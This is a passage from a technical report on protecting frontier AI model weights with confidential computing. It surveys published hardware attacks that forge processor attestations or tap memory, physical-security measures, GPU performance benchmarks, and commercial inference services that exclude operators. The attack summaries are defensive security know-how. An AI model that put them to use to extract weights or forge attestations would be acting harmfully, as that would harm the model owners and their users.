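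A thief who forges an attestation still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a network path to the key service, and may also need a credential, such as the machine role in AWS's example. The extracted Intel key could not sign a Nitro attestation document, because AWS's hypervisor signs those. A company that uses Intel's or AMD's attestation directly, on rented servers in many places, depends much more on the chipmakers' keys staying secret.

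In 2026, researchers published Fabricked, an attack on AMD servers that requires no physical access. It let a malicious cloud host read and write the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's machine.

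*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a second software-only attack, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The manufacturer sets this seed permanently in fuses, so a firmware update can't replace one that an attacker has copied. A key service can refuse the affected processor model, which may be the only safe response for weights if the owner can't tell which chips an attacker has had access to.

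### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. In its announcement on *TEE.fail*, which also names WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel maintains that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. It also gave the Battering RAM researchers that answer, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

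*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but includes basic ones. One stated goal is that interposers on DDR memory, or on PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU, cannot leak data or code. But NVIDIA relies on Intel's and AMD's encryption to protect data in main memory, and both companies say they do not defend against this kind of device.

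The makers have a reasonable case for not promising to resist every attack by someone holding the machine. They would have to defend every wire on the board, and encryption with fresh values slows the machine and uses memory. A new design would not help customers who already own the processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, could change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor*, written in September 2026, describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

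AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, and lists firmware updates that AMD released in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. AMD probably fixed this flaw because it could do so with firmware.

Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers designed these protections for data centers, where the operator provides physical security, but that many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator at all. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, even one in an attacker's home. De Meulemeester and colleagues summarized the sales pitch as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, faults companies of all sizes for exaggerated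 promises.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model does not settle whether it covers an interposer in a memory slot, which falls between the plugged-in devices it includes and the invasive work on chips it generally excludes. Given the makers' position, an AI company can use confidential computing to keep out a cloud's remote administrators, but it has to rely on locks, guards and procedures to keep out the people who work on the data-center floor.

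### Memory inside the GPU package

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the GPU memory that holds most of a large model's weights, is not on plug-in modules. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the H100's processor and HBM are in a single package, so there is no slot for an interposer.

An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) treat this as out of scope in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They expect that an attempt would probably destroy the chip, because the package has many dense layers.

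If someone did reach the connections on an H100, they could probably read the weights, because its HBM is not encrypted. Published accounts disagree about whether the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt theirs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell's B100 introduces HBM encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both Hopper and Blackwell control which code may read the memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because encrypting every access would slow them too much. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists encrypted links between GPUs as a Blackwell improvement but not encrypted HBM, which fits the 2026 account better. An AI company should assume that weights in Blackwell's HBM are unencrypted until NVIDIA says otherwise.

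The connections outside the package are easier to reach, but NVIDIA's encryption there avoids the weakness that WireTap and *TEE.fail* exploited. The encryption between the processor and the GPU uses a value that changes with each message, so identical data produces different ciphertext every time. The receiving end also detects altered or repeated messages. This protection matters for weights because earlier work, cited by Gu and colleagues, reconstructed models by eavesdropping on unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic.

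When one protected virtual machine uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, the data on the links between the GPUs is unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it. GPUs running a model together mostly exchange intermediate results, so someone tapping the links would be more likely to learn about users' prompts than to collect the weights.

Outsiders have tested only part of this. Gu and colleagues tested data transfers between an AMD processor and a single H100. They could not test a protected machine with several GPUs because their system did not support it. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed, so they inferred what its security processors do from NVIDIA's patents and the traffic they observed. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. None of the four memory attacks tapped HBM.

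*TEE.fail* did not need to probe HBM. A protected virtual machine on the main processor holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full rights to configure the GPU. If an attacker can impersonate that virtual machine, the key service will send the weight key to the attacker's computer, and the weights will never enter a protected GPU. The difficulty of probing HBM therefore protects a model only as long as the processor's attestation is sound.

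When someone switches an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode on or off, the GPU has to reset, and it blocks access to its memory until its firmware has wiped any leftover data. A company could use this to strengthen a repair route that erases a server's secrets before a debug image starts. The company would still need to be sure that the firmware had wiped the memory, and outsiders cannot read that firmware.

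### Keeping people away from the hardware

All four memory attacks require someone to alter a machine by hand. Guards, cages and inspection can prevent that, and it is much harder to do in a guarded cloud data center than on a privately owned server. The measures differ depending on who has the opportunity to alter the machine.

A shipper may be alone with a server for days, so Apple checks its PCC servers both before and after shipping, according to its 2024 description of the system. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data center, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the node's certificate only after these checks. For its nodes in Google's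 data centers, Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware.

Such an inspection would probably reveal an interposer, a visible extra board. An image would not show an altered setting inside a memory chip, as in BadRAM, so the later checks would have to find it. Apple's process also covers the server mainly up to installation. After that, Apple depends on the tamper switch and the data center's security. It also spreads users' requests over many nodes, but this does not protect weights.

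A technician has less time but a legitimate reason to open the case. The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, about as long as a repair might take. Schneier's post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a report that *TEE.fail* takes three minutes once the device is in place. Supervision therefore has to cover the whole visit. A company can require two people at every open rack, so that a dishonest technician needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

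Google focuses on preventing someone who can touch a machine from controlling its software. It gives staff access to its secure cabinets only for a specific task and a limited time. It also removes unused ports, but this would not stop an interposer, which uses a memory slot that the server needs. The alarms on cabinet doors and cases, which can trigger a shutdown and a wipe, would be more useful.

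An AI company could connect such alarms to its key service. To fit an interposer to an ordinary server, a technician has to turn the power off, which clears the weights from the main memory and the GPUs. The server must then request the weight key again when it restarts. If the case has been opened, or the server has lost power without a scheduled repair, the key service could withhold the key until a second team has inspected the machine. The alarm should reach the key service by a route that does not pass through the server, since a tampered server could report that nothing had happened. AWS's example key policy checks only the machine's role and software, so a company would have to add these checks itself.

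Repair contractors receive parts that have left the building. Main memory and GPU memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but disks and firmware chips do not. A company can wipe a working disk before it leaves, but a failed disk may not accept the wipe command, so destroying it on site is safer. Encrypting the disk with a key that exists only on the running server helps in both cases.

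Failed processors and GPUs need the same care because they could help a thief even if they hold no data. NVIDIA sets a unique secret key in the fuses of each GPU, and anyone who has the GPU can get a genuine attestation from it. Chuang and colleagues used an attestation from one computer on another, so a thief could do the same with one from a discarded GPU. The company should remove the part from its list of accepted hardware and destroy it. NVIDIA can also revoke a GPU's certificate, but only if it knows the GPU has been stolen or scrapped.

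None of this stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home. Chuang and colleagues recommend two remedies, and report that some blockchain services are adopting them. The first is a location check, in which a customer confirms that a processor is in a secure cloud data center. The second, which is stricter, is to accept only listed processors in known, secure places and refuse all others, even genuine ones. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related arrangement in which an organization vouches for particular machines.

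A list of approved processors suits a company that serves its own model better than a public blockchain, because the company already knows which servers it rents or owns. The thief's own server would fail the check, so the thief would have to extract a key from a listed machine inside a guarded building. But anyone who can add a processor to the list can admit a machine they control, so changes to the list need the same approvals as changes to the key policy.

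A company that rents its servers must also trust the cloud provider to carry out most of these measures, and people disagree about whether the provider itself is likely to steal weights. NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro did not cover physical security, so it does not show whether an AWS technician could fit an interposer to a server unnoticed.

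## Measured costs of closing off GPU servers

When a company uses confidential computing to keep its cloud provider's administrators away from a model, the main drawback is lost speed. Removing its own engineers' shell access as well doesn't slow the server further, but staff then need other ways to repair GPUs and update their drivers. Researchers and vendors published many measurements of the lost speed in 2025 and 2026, but much less about the extra maintenance work.

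### Why a large model is harder to enclose

An ordinary virtual machine fits inside one server, and so does a small model that summarizes emails for a phone. A leading company's largest model may not:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB of memory. The eight-GPU H100 server that NVIDIA lists among its supported systems has 640 GB of GPU memory (8 × 80 GB), so the model needs at least two such servers, even before counting memory for users' conversations. The servers exchange intermediate results while the model generates a reply, so the protection must also cover the connection between them.

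Newer hardware raises this limit. According to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, NVIDIA's B300 GPU has 288 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 TB, enough to hold the whole model. A GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 such GPUs and has about 20.7 TB. A model with three trillion parameters would not fit in the B300 server but would take up about a seventh of the rack's memory. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI already runs some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on such racks at Google Cloud. To enclose a model served this way, a company has to protect dozens of GPUs, their main processors and all the links between them.

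### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how a model's owner could send encrypted weights to servers that other people run. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains the GPU's part. Together, they give this sequence:

1. The host starts a guest virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts the guest's memory with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The hypervisor never has the key.
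2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Firewalls in its hardware close off a region of its memory to the host.
3. The guest and the GPU agree on keys for the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report on its own state with a secret key that NVIDIA fused into it at the factory. The main processor signs a report on the guest's software. A verification service compares both with approved values.
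5. If both reports pass, the model's owner releases the key to the weights, and the guest decrypts them in its protected memory.
6. The guest encrypts the weights again and places them in a staging area in ordinary memory, known as a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy and decrypts it inside its closed-off region.
7. The GPU answers requests. Prompts, commands and replies also cross the link in encrypted form.

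The staging area is necessary because the GPU can't read the guest's encrypted memory directly, the way it reads memory on an ordinary server. The sequence also depends on the reports in step 4 being genuine, and *TEE.fail* demonstrates faking such reports with a GPU in another computer.

None of these steps removes a login from the guest. In October 2026, NVIDIA added a mode called Confidential Bare Metal that lets developers of frontier models run their own software on whole rented servers, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. NVIDIA says AI labs operate and verify this environment themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside it. A lab would still have to lock out its own engineers, who control more of the software on these servers than they would in a guest.

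### Links between GPUs and between servers

All three generations of GPU with a confidential mode encrypt the link to the main processor. They differ mainly in how they protect traffic between GPUs.

**Hopper (H100 and H200).** Traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. NVIDIA instead isolates a server's GPUs and the switches between them as one trusted group, so the switches can add up partial results as data passes through, which saves the GPUs work.

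**Blackwell (B200 and B300).** The GPUs encrypt the data they send one another, and NVIDIA no longer treats the switches as trusted. Switches can't do arithmetic on encrypted data, so in confidential mode NVIDIA turns off addition in the switches and the GPUs do it instead. At first, this protection covered up to eight GPUs in one server. The October announcement extended support to Blackwell racks, including the GB300 racks that Google Cloud rents out.

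NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. It encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat, so the whole rack forms a single protected area. NVIDIA promises nearly the speed of an unprotected rack, but its product page gives no measurements.

Traffic that leaves a server over the ordinary network is a harder problem. In a normal cluster, a network card can read GPU memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the GPU to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's main processor, and then to the other GPU, with encryption on both processor-to-GPU links.

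This affects the two H100 servers in the example above. It also affects companies that use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write replies, because the first group has to send its working memory to the second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay. The TDISP standard would bring network cards and GPUs inside the protected guest, but the systems they tested do not support it yet.

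### Trainium and TPUs

Amazon and Google also run models on their own AI chips. With AWS's Trainium chips, Nitro gives customers a host that AWS's operators cannot log in to and attestation of the instance's software. As with GPUs, AWS does not list the chips' own memory among the memory it encrypts.

Google runs Private AI Compute on its TPU chips. *OpenPcc*, a 2026 paper that compares six designs for confidential inference, describes the attestation of these chips as proprietary and points out that Google both runs the service and controls the hardware's root of trust. A company that rents TPUs depends on Google for both, whereas one that rents NVIDIA GPUs from a cloud provider can check a signature from a company other than the provider. The benchmarks below all used NVIDIA GPUs.

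### What the benchmarks found

Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second for all its users together. If confidential mode reduces it, a company needs more servers to handle the same load:

extra servers needed = 1 ÷ (1 − loss) − 1

Published measurements of lost throughput range from 3%, which requires about 3% more servers, to 39%, which requires 64% more. The most useful results come from tests that ran the same model on the same type of hardware with confidential mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a server from Google Cloud. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested two generations of GPU for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference. The serving programs in the table are SGLang, which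 NEAR AI used, and vLLM, a similar open-source program.

| Test | GPUs | Model and serving software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Language model inference | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B on standard vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM | 30–48% |
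| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 on modified SGLang | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B on modified SGLang | 1–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, as percentages of throughput in confidential mode. A company would need that much extra capacity to make up the loss, whereas the table gives the loss as a percentage of throughput without confidential mode. The team also ran the server with Secure Boot off, so their results are for a setup that was not fully locked down.

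Most of the spread comes from the software. Asad and Grunseid saw losses of more than a third and of about 1% on the same type of GPU, and the main difference was whether someone had adapted the serving program to confidential mode. Customers can move a model into a protected environment without code changes, as NVIDIA advertises, but they may then see the larger loss. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal speed is also higher than the average of about 96% over the 14 loads in its own table.

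Wang and colleagues found that confidential mode increased the average wait for the first token by 22% for Mistral 7B and 28% for Qwen3. With 32 simultaneous requests, the protected Qwen3 server had reached its limit and the unprotected one had not, so the typical wait was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the other. At higher loads, where both servers were near their limits, the gap fell to about 10%. A company that tests confidential mode only on a lightly loaded server could therefore buy too few GPUs.

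The loss seems to depend more on how much the GPU has to calculate for each token than on the size of the model's file. In Verma and Drean's tests on one H200, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70-billion-parameter one lost only 1%. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a larger loss for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B than for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it probably gives the GPU less to calculate than Mistral 7B does.

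Keeping weights enclosed from the start of training, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested for dangerous models, would reduce performance more. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 10–13% for most training runs on eight B200s. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18–32% on eight H200s or B300s, with the largest when they trained only a small part of the model.

### Why busy servers lose less

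In confidential mode, a GPU calculates at almost its normal speed. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave it. To produce each token, the main processor sends the GPU a long series of commands. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, or about 12 more. They model the result as follows:

added time per step = commands per step × 12 microseconds

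In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the serving program sent about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. Measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, close to the prediction, and throughput fell by a third. When the server handles more users at once, the GPU has more to calculate in each step but receives about the same number of commands, so the same delay would add only 15% to a step that normally takes 15 milliseconds.

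*EnclaveX* (2026) also found, on an H200, that the performance loss was high for short prompts and small batches and fell as both grew. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern when they ran Kimi K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, on eight B300s. The time between tokens rose by 118% for a single request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts.

Engineers can also reduce the number of commands. NVIDIA's software lets a program record a fixed sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without recording but 4% longer with it.

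A second delay comes at the end of each step, when the main processor copies the new token from the GPU. Normally, the serving program prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. This caused the 34–39% loss with standard SGLang. Asad and Grunseid's modified version runs the copy in a separate worker, which almost eliminates the loss.

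GPUs that share a model also have to exchange partial results, and adapting the serving program does not remove this overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% less bandwidth between B200s, and small messages took four times as long. The performance loss was greatest while the GPUs read a prompt, which involves large exchanges. With the same prompt length, the loss fell from 14% for 256-token replies to 1% for 2,048-token replies, because reading the prompt took up a smaller share of the total time.

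Longer prompts can increase the loss. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax's attention calculations, which relate each word to the others, across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts went from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, because longer prompts meant more traffic between the GPUs. For a model they did not split this way, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew. A company can therefore reduce the loss by splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

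Verma and Drean suspect that the added delay between GPUs comes from a fixed setup time in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Encryption may not be the main cause, since they found that each exchange took about 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links. If they are right, NVIDIA could reduce the delay by changing the firmware, while companies that run models can only reduce the number of exchanges.

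Some techniques for speeding up service also work less well on closed-off servers. In speculative decoding, a model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more traffic between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the loss on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### How long the weights take to load

A server without a shell has to restart more often, because staff repair it by installing a new image. The guest must then fetch the weights and send them through the encrypted link again. Suppose eight B300s load the one-trillion-parameter model, with 125 GB for each GPU:

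loading time = data per GPU ÷ speed of its link

Verma and Drean measured a normal speed of 55.7 GB per second, at which loading takes just over 2 seconds. In confidential mode, they measured 4–11 GB per second by the usual method and 15 GB per second by a method that is normally slower. Asad and Grunseid measured as little as 3.5 GB per second on a B200. At these confidential-mode speeds, loading takes between 8 and 36 seconds, if all the GPUs load at once without slowing one another down.

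Neither team timed a complete load of a large model, and storage may well be slower than the link. If storage delivers 10 GB per second to the whole server, reading 1 TB takes 100 seconds with or without confidential mode. Whichever is slower, the extra time is small for a server that restarts for a new release or a repair, but it matters more for a company that often switches models on the same GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also advise against keeping part of a model or its working memory in main memory, because that sends data over the slow link while users wait.

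### Failing GPUs, drivers and diagnostics

GPU servers need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed more than half of them to GPUs or their memory. That is about one interruption for every 2,000 days of GPU use:

16,000 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 2,060 GPU-days

At that rate, a company with 10,000 GPUs would see about five interruptions a day. This comparison is rough because training loads GPUs differently from serving, and the figures are for an older generation of GPU. Meta also reported that only three interruptions needed major manual intervention, because automation handled the others. That is encouraging for a design without a shell, though finding out why a GPU failed is harder than restarting a job.

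Several standard tools require root access, including NVIDIA's command for resetting a GPU and its script for collecting information for support staff. The GPU's driver runs in the operating system's kernel, with full rights over the guest, so a faulty or malicious driver could expose the weights. In a closed design, the driver therefore has to be part of the signed image.

Confidential mode disables some diagnostic tools, even for administrators. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA turns off detailed profiling of GPU programs, and some precise timers, because they could leak protected data. To trace individual commands, they had to switch on the GPU's debug mode. A key service can withhold weights from a GPU in that mode, since the GPU's attestation report shows whether debugging is enabled.

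Serving code changes often, and confidential mode adds more changes. NVIDIA's benchmark used a released version of SGLang plus two sets of changes still in development. A company that wants to keep losses to 1–3% has to follow such work closely and put each new version through review, signing and staged release. If it updates less often to save review time, it may end up with slower servers or unpatched flaws.

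A fixed list of requests could replace much of this access:

| Need | Usual approach | Fixed request | What still needs another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU reports errors | Log in, read the error counters, reset the GPU | Return the counters, reset the GPU, or take the server out of service | A fault that comes and goes |
| The vendor wants a full hardware test | Stop the service and run the test program as root | Erase the secrets, start a signed test image, return pass or fail | A test that the signed image does not include |
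| A new driver | Install it on the running server | Install an approved image and restart | Trying an unreleased driver, which needs a separate machine |
| A change to the serving code | Edit or replace the program and restart it | Install an approved image on a few servers first | Detailed profiling, which needs a copy without secrets |

The requests for counters and resets carry little risk if they return only fixed fields. The hardware test is riskier because, like the debug route described earlier, it relies on the server to erase the weights first. The same request can fix a problem that looks like a hardware fault. Asad and Grunseid found that after a test, a GPU could show full use but run slowly until they rebooted the server. This problem made one workload appear to lose 16% when its real loss was 2%.

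Some providers already offer part of such a list. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out GPU servers, lets customers control whole machines through an API from the start of a rental to the end. But customers also get direct access to the hardware, so an AI company would have to restrict what its own staff can do with the machines.

### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* describes an open-source prototype, released in June 2026, that combines confidential GPUs with a server image without administrative access. The image has no SSH server, shell, privileged account or package manager, and accepts only inference and attestation requests. The developers wanted a service like Apple's PCC that others could run on hardware they can buy.

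A user's request goes through these steps:

1. The inference server creates a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
2. It collects attestation reports from its Intel processor and its H100. Intel's verification service checks both and signs a single statement that also covers the server's public key.
3. A gateway passes the statement and the public key to the user's software and stores the statement for later users. The gateway can't decrypt requests.
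4. The user's software checks the signature, the reported hardware and software, and the link between the statement and the public key.
5. If all three pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. The server answers and erases the prompt and its working data.

The check in step 2 takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one statement. If N requests do so,

attestation time per request = 2,032 ÷ N + 1.5 milliseconds

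That is about 22 milliseconds per request for 100 requests, and less than 4 for 1,000. The developers compared the full system with the same service without confidential computing, using Llama 3 8B on one H100. They varied the prompt from 32 to 1,024 tokens and the batch from 1 to 64 requests. The wait for the first token increased by a median of 6.7%, and throughput fell by a median of 3.8%. The worst case was the shortest prompt in the smallest batch, where the wait was 29% longer. The slowdown was small for this model, which fits easily on one GPU.

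The prototype is less complete than the design. *OpenPcc* credits its system with all seven properties on which it compares services, including user anonymity and reproducible builds, but later says that the prototype has no relay to hide users' network addresses and that outsiders cannot yet rebuild and check its Debian-based image. The user's software also accepts servers that Intel's service marks as out of date, and these may have known flaws. The paper's security analysis says confidential mode encrypts the H100's memory, but NVIDIA's own account of the chip and Verma and Drean's account both say it does not.

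The developers designed OpenPcc to protect prompts. Its lack of a shell would also help protect weights, but the design has no key service that withholds weights from unapproved servers. It also covers only one processor and one GPU. The developers write that nobody has yet specified how a single attestation should describe a model spread over several GPUs and servers, as a trillion-parameter model on H100s would have to be.

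## Inference services that already exclude operators

OpenPcc is a prototype that runs on a single GPU. Larger companies already run services whose contents, they say, their own staff cannot read. They do this mainly to attract customers who would otherwise not share confidential material with an AI provider, but some also have legal reasons. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A company that cannot read its users' chats has less to hand over. The post also credits these services with protecting model weights, a benefit the companies rarely mention.

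### Amazon Bedrock's Mantle

AWS says operators have no way to sign in to the machines that run Mantle, the engine that runs models on Amazon Bedrock, or to read prompts and replies. Mantle's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, described the design in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 23, 2025). Bedrock's baseline had been to give operators only the access they needed, for short periods, and to log and audit it. SSH, Session Manager and serial consoles "aren't installed anywhere in Mantle", so staff use automation and administrative APIs. AWS also requires a signature on every update to the inference software and verifies it before deployment.

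On an ordinary Nitro server, AWS blocks operator access to the host and leaves the customer to block access to the guest. Bedrock runs inference in an account that AWS owns, so AWS had to block access to both. It used the same instance attestation that it offers customers, and the services that handle weights or process prompts also have signed measurements from NitroTPM.

The companies that make the models have no access to that account. Anthropic's engineers therefore can't log in to the servers that run Claude on Bedrock, so one fewer group of insiders can reach those copies of the weights. But Anthropic has to rely on AWS to protect them.

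According to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, Bedrock has two addresses for inference requests, and both use the Mantle engine. Anthropic's Claude models are available through either address. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, a guide for users of its gateway, lists Claude Mythos Preview, which accepts up to a million tokens of input. A commercial service is therefore running a frontier model on servers that, by AWS's account, have no login. This is better evidence that the approach is practical than a benchmark on one GPU, although AWS gives no figures for Mantle's speed, outages or repair times.

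The evidence for Mantle's security is thinner. It comes from AWS, whose post cites no outside review. NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro predates Mantle by more than two years. AWS doesn't describe a way for Bedrock customers to obtain and check Mantle's measurements. It also doesn't explain which system compares them with approved values, or whether a server that fails is denied the key to the weights. AWS's promise about operators covers customers' data. The lack of a login should also keep staff from copying weights, but AWS makes no separate commitment to the companies that own them.

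Mantle also keeps more information than Apple's original PCC design allows. It stores conversations by default in one of Bedrock's request formats so that a customer can continue them later. One of the two addresses also offers web search and background tasks. These features need storage and outside connections. AWS's December post does not explain how it protects the stored conversations.

### Apple's servers in Google's data centers

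In June 2026, Apple moved some of its most demanding requests to Google Cloud, including complex reasoning and tasks in which a model uses tools on the user's behalf. Its own data centers still handle other requests. *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026) identifies the model as FM Cloud Pro and attributes the news to Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi. Apple developed its new generation of models with technology from Google's Gemini.

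The move adds a second company's operators, since Google's staff run the buildings and the machines. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its customers' devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The machines use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, both in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to keep out someone with privileged access to the host. Its ban on privileged access and its promise of public inspection cover the host's firmware and operating system as well as the guest. A malicious host can sometimes defeat the processor's protection through software, as the Fabricked attack did on AMD servers. But if nobody can log in to the host, an attacker first needs another way to control it.

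Apple also guards against forged attestations. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, it requires evidence from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors. A thief who extracted an Intel signing key, as *TEE.fail* did, would still lack the second vendor's key. Apple doesn't say which vendors it pairs for which component. The pairing matters because Titan comes from Google, whose staff are among the people Apple wants to exclude.

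The third measure is an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. Nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without being noticed. The ledger resembles the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues recommended.

Inside the server, Apple divides the work so that one bug exposes less:

- A separate process, isolated from the rest, reads the first data that arrives with each request.
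- The shared inference software runs for only a short time before the server replaces it.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and accepts no input from outside.

An attacker could take over the inference program by sending a malformed request, as happened at NEAR AI. The attacker could then read the prompts that the program was handling until the server replaced the program, but could not take the keys that decrypt other requests. Separating the keys from the inference program protects model weights much less, because the program holds the weights the whole time.

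Apple did not switch on every protection at the start. It planned to add the rest gradually during a summer preview, and in June it did not say which ones were missing.

Outside auditors have checked part of the older system. Apple commissions quarterly SOC 3 reports, in which an independent auditor examines Apple's controls over the previous 12 months. The reports cover how Apple prepares PCC nodes, keeps verifying them and protects the information on them. Unlike NCC Group's review of AWS, they assess whether the controls operated effectively as well as how they were designed. But the auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services. The latest report that Apple listed in July 2026 covers the year to April 30, before the servers at Google were announced.

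### Google's Private AI Compute

Google plans to add persistent memory to Private AI Compute, which would let an assistant pick up on one device what a user told it on another. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces the memory layer, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, also describes it as a plan. NCC Group's 2025 audit of the service predates the plan. A short break-in exposes little if a service deletes each request after answering it. But an intruder who reached a user's stored memory could learn what the user had told the assistant over months, so the keys to that memory need stronger protection than the key to one session.

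Google also claims to protect weights in a different product, the TPU 8tx, which it announced on November 9, 2026, for cloud customers such as banks and health services. *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) reports that the system uses the same silicon as Google's TPU 8t training chip and adds confidential computing, which protects data and model weights while the chip works on them. Google says this has almost no effect on speed. NVIDIA made a similar claim for its GPUs, but independent tests confirmed it only when engineers had adapted the serving software.

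In TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Williams calls the TPU 8tx Google's first confidential TPU. Google pairs it with AMD CPUs instead of its own. AMD treats physical attacks on memory as out of scope, and that limit applies here if the system relies on AMD's memory encryption. Williams does not say whether Google will use the new chips for Private AI Compute.

### OpenAI's and Cohere's services for businesses

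OpenAI's servers are a closer match to the question than Apple's because they hold some of the most valuable weights in the world. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware that keeps prompts and replies encrypted and attests to what it runs, so that in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot read a request while the model answers it. OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that OpenAI lists the product as an alpha, or early test version, and has not set a price.

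The two reports describe protection only for customers' data. If OpenAI's engineers really can't access the memory of these servers, they can't copy the weights from it. But OpenAI has other copies of the weights, and a small pilot doesn't change the servers its other customers use. So far, outsiders also have little to examine beyond OpenAI's promise that customers will be able to verify the hardware's attestation.

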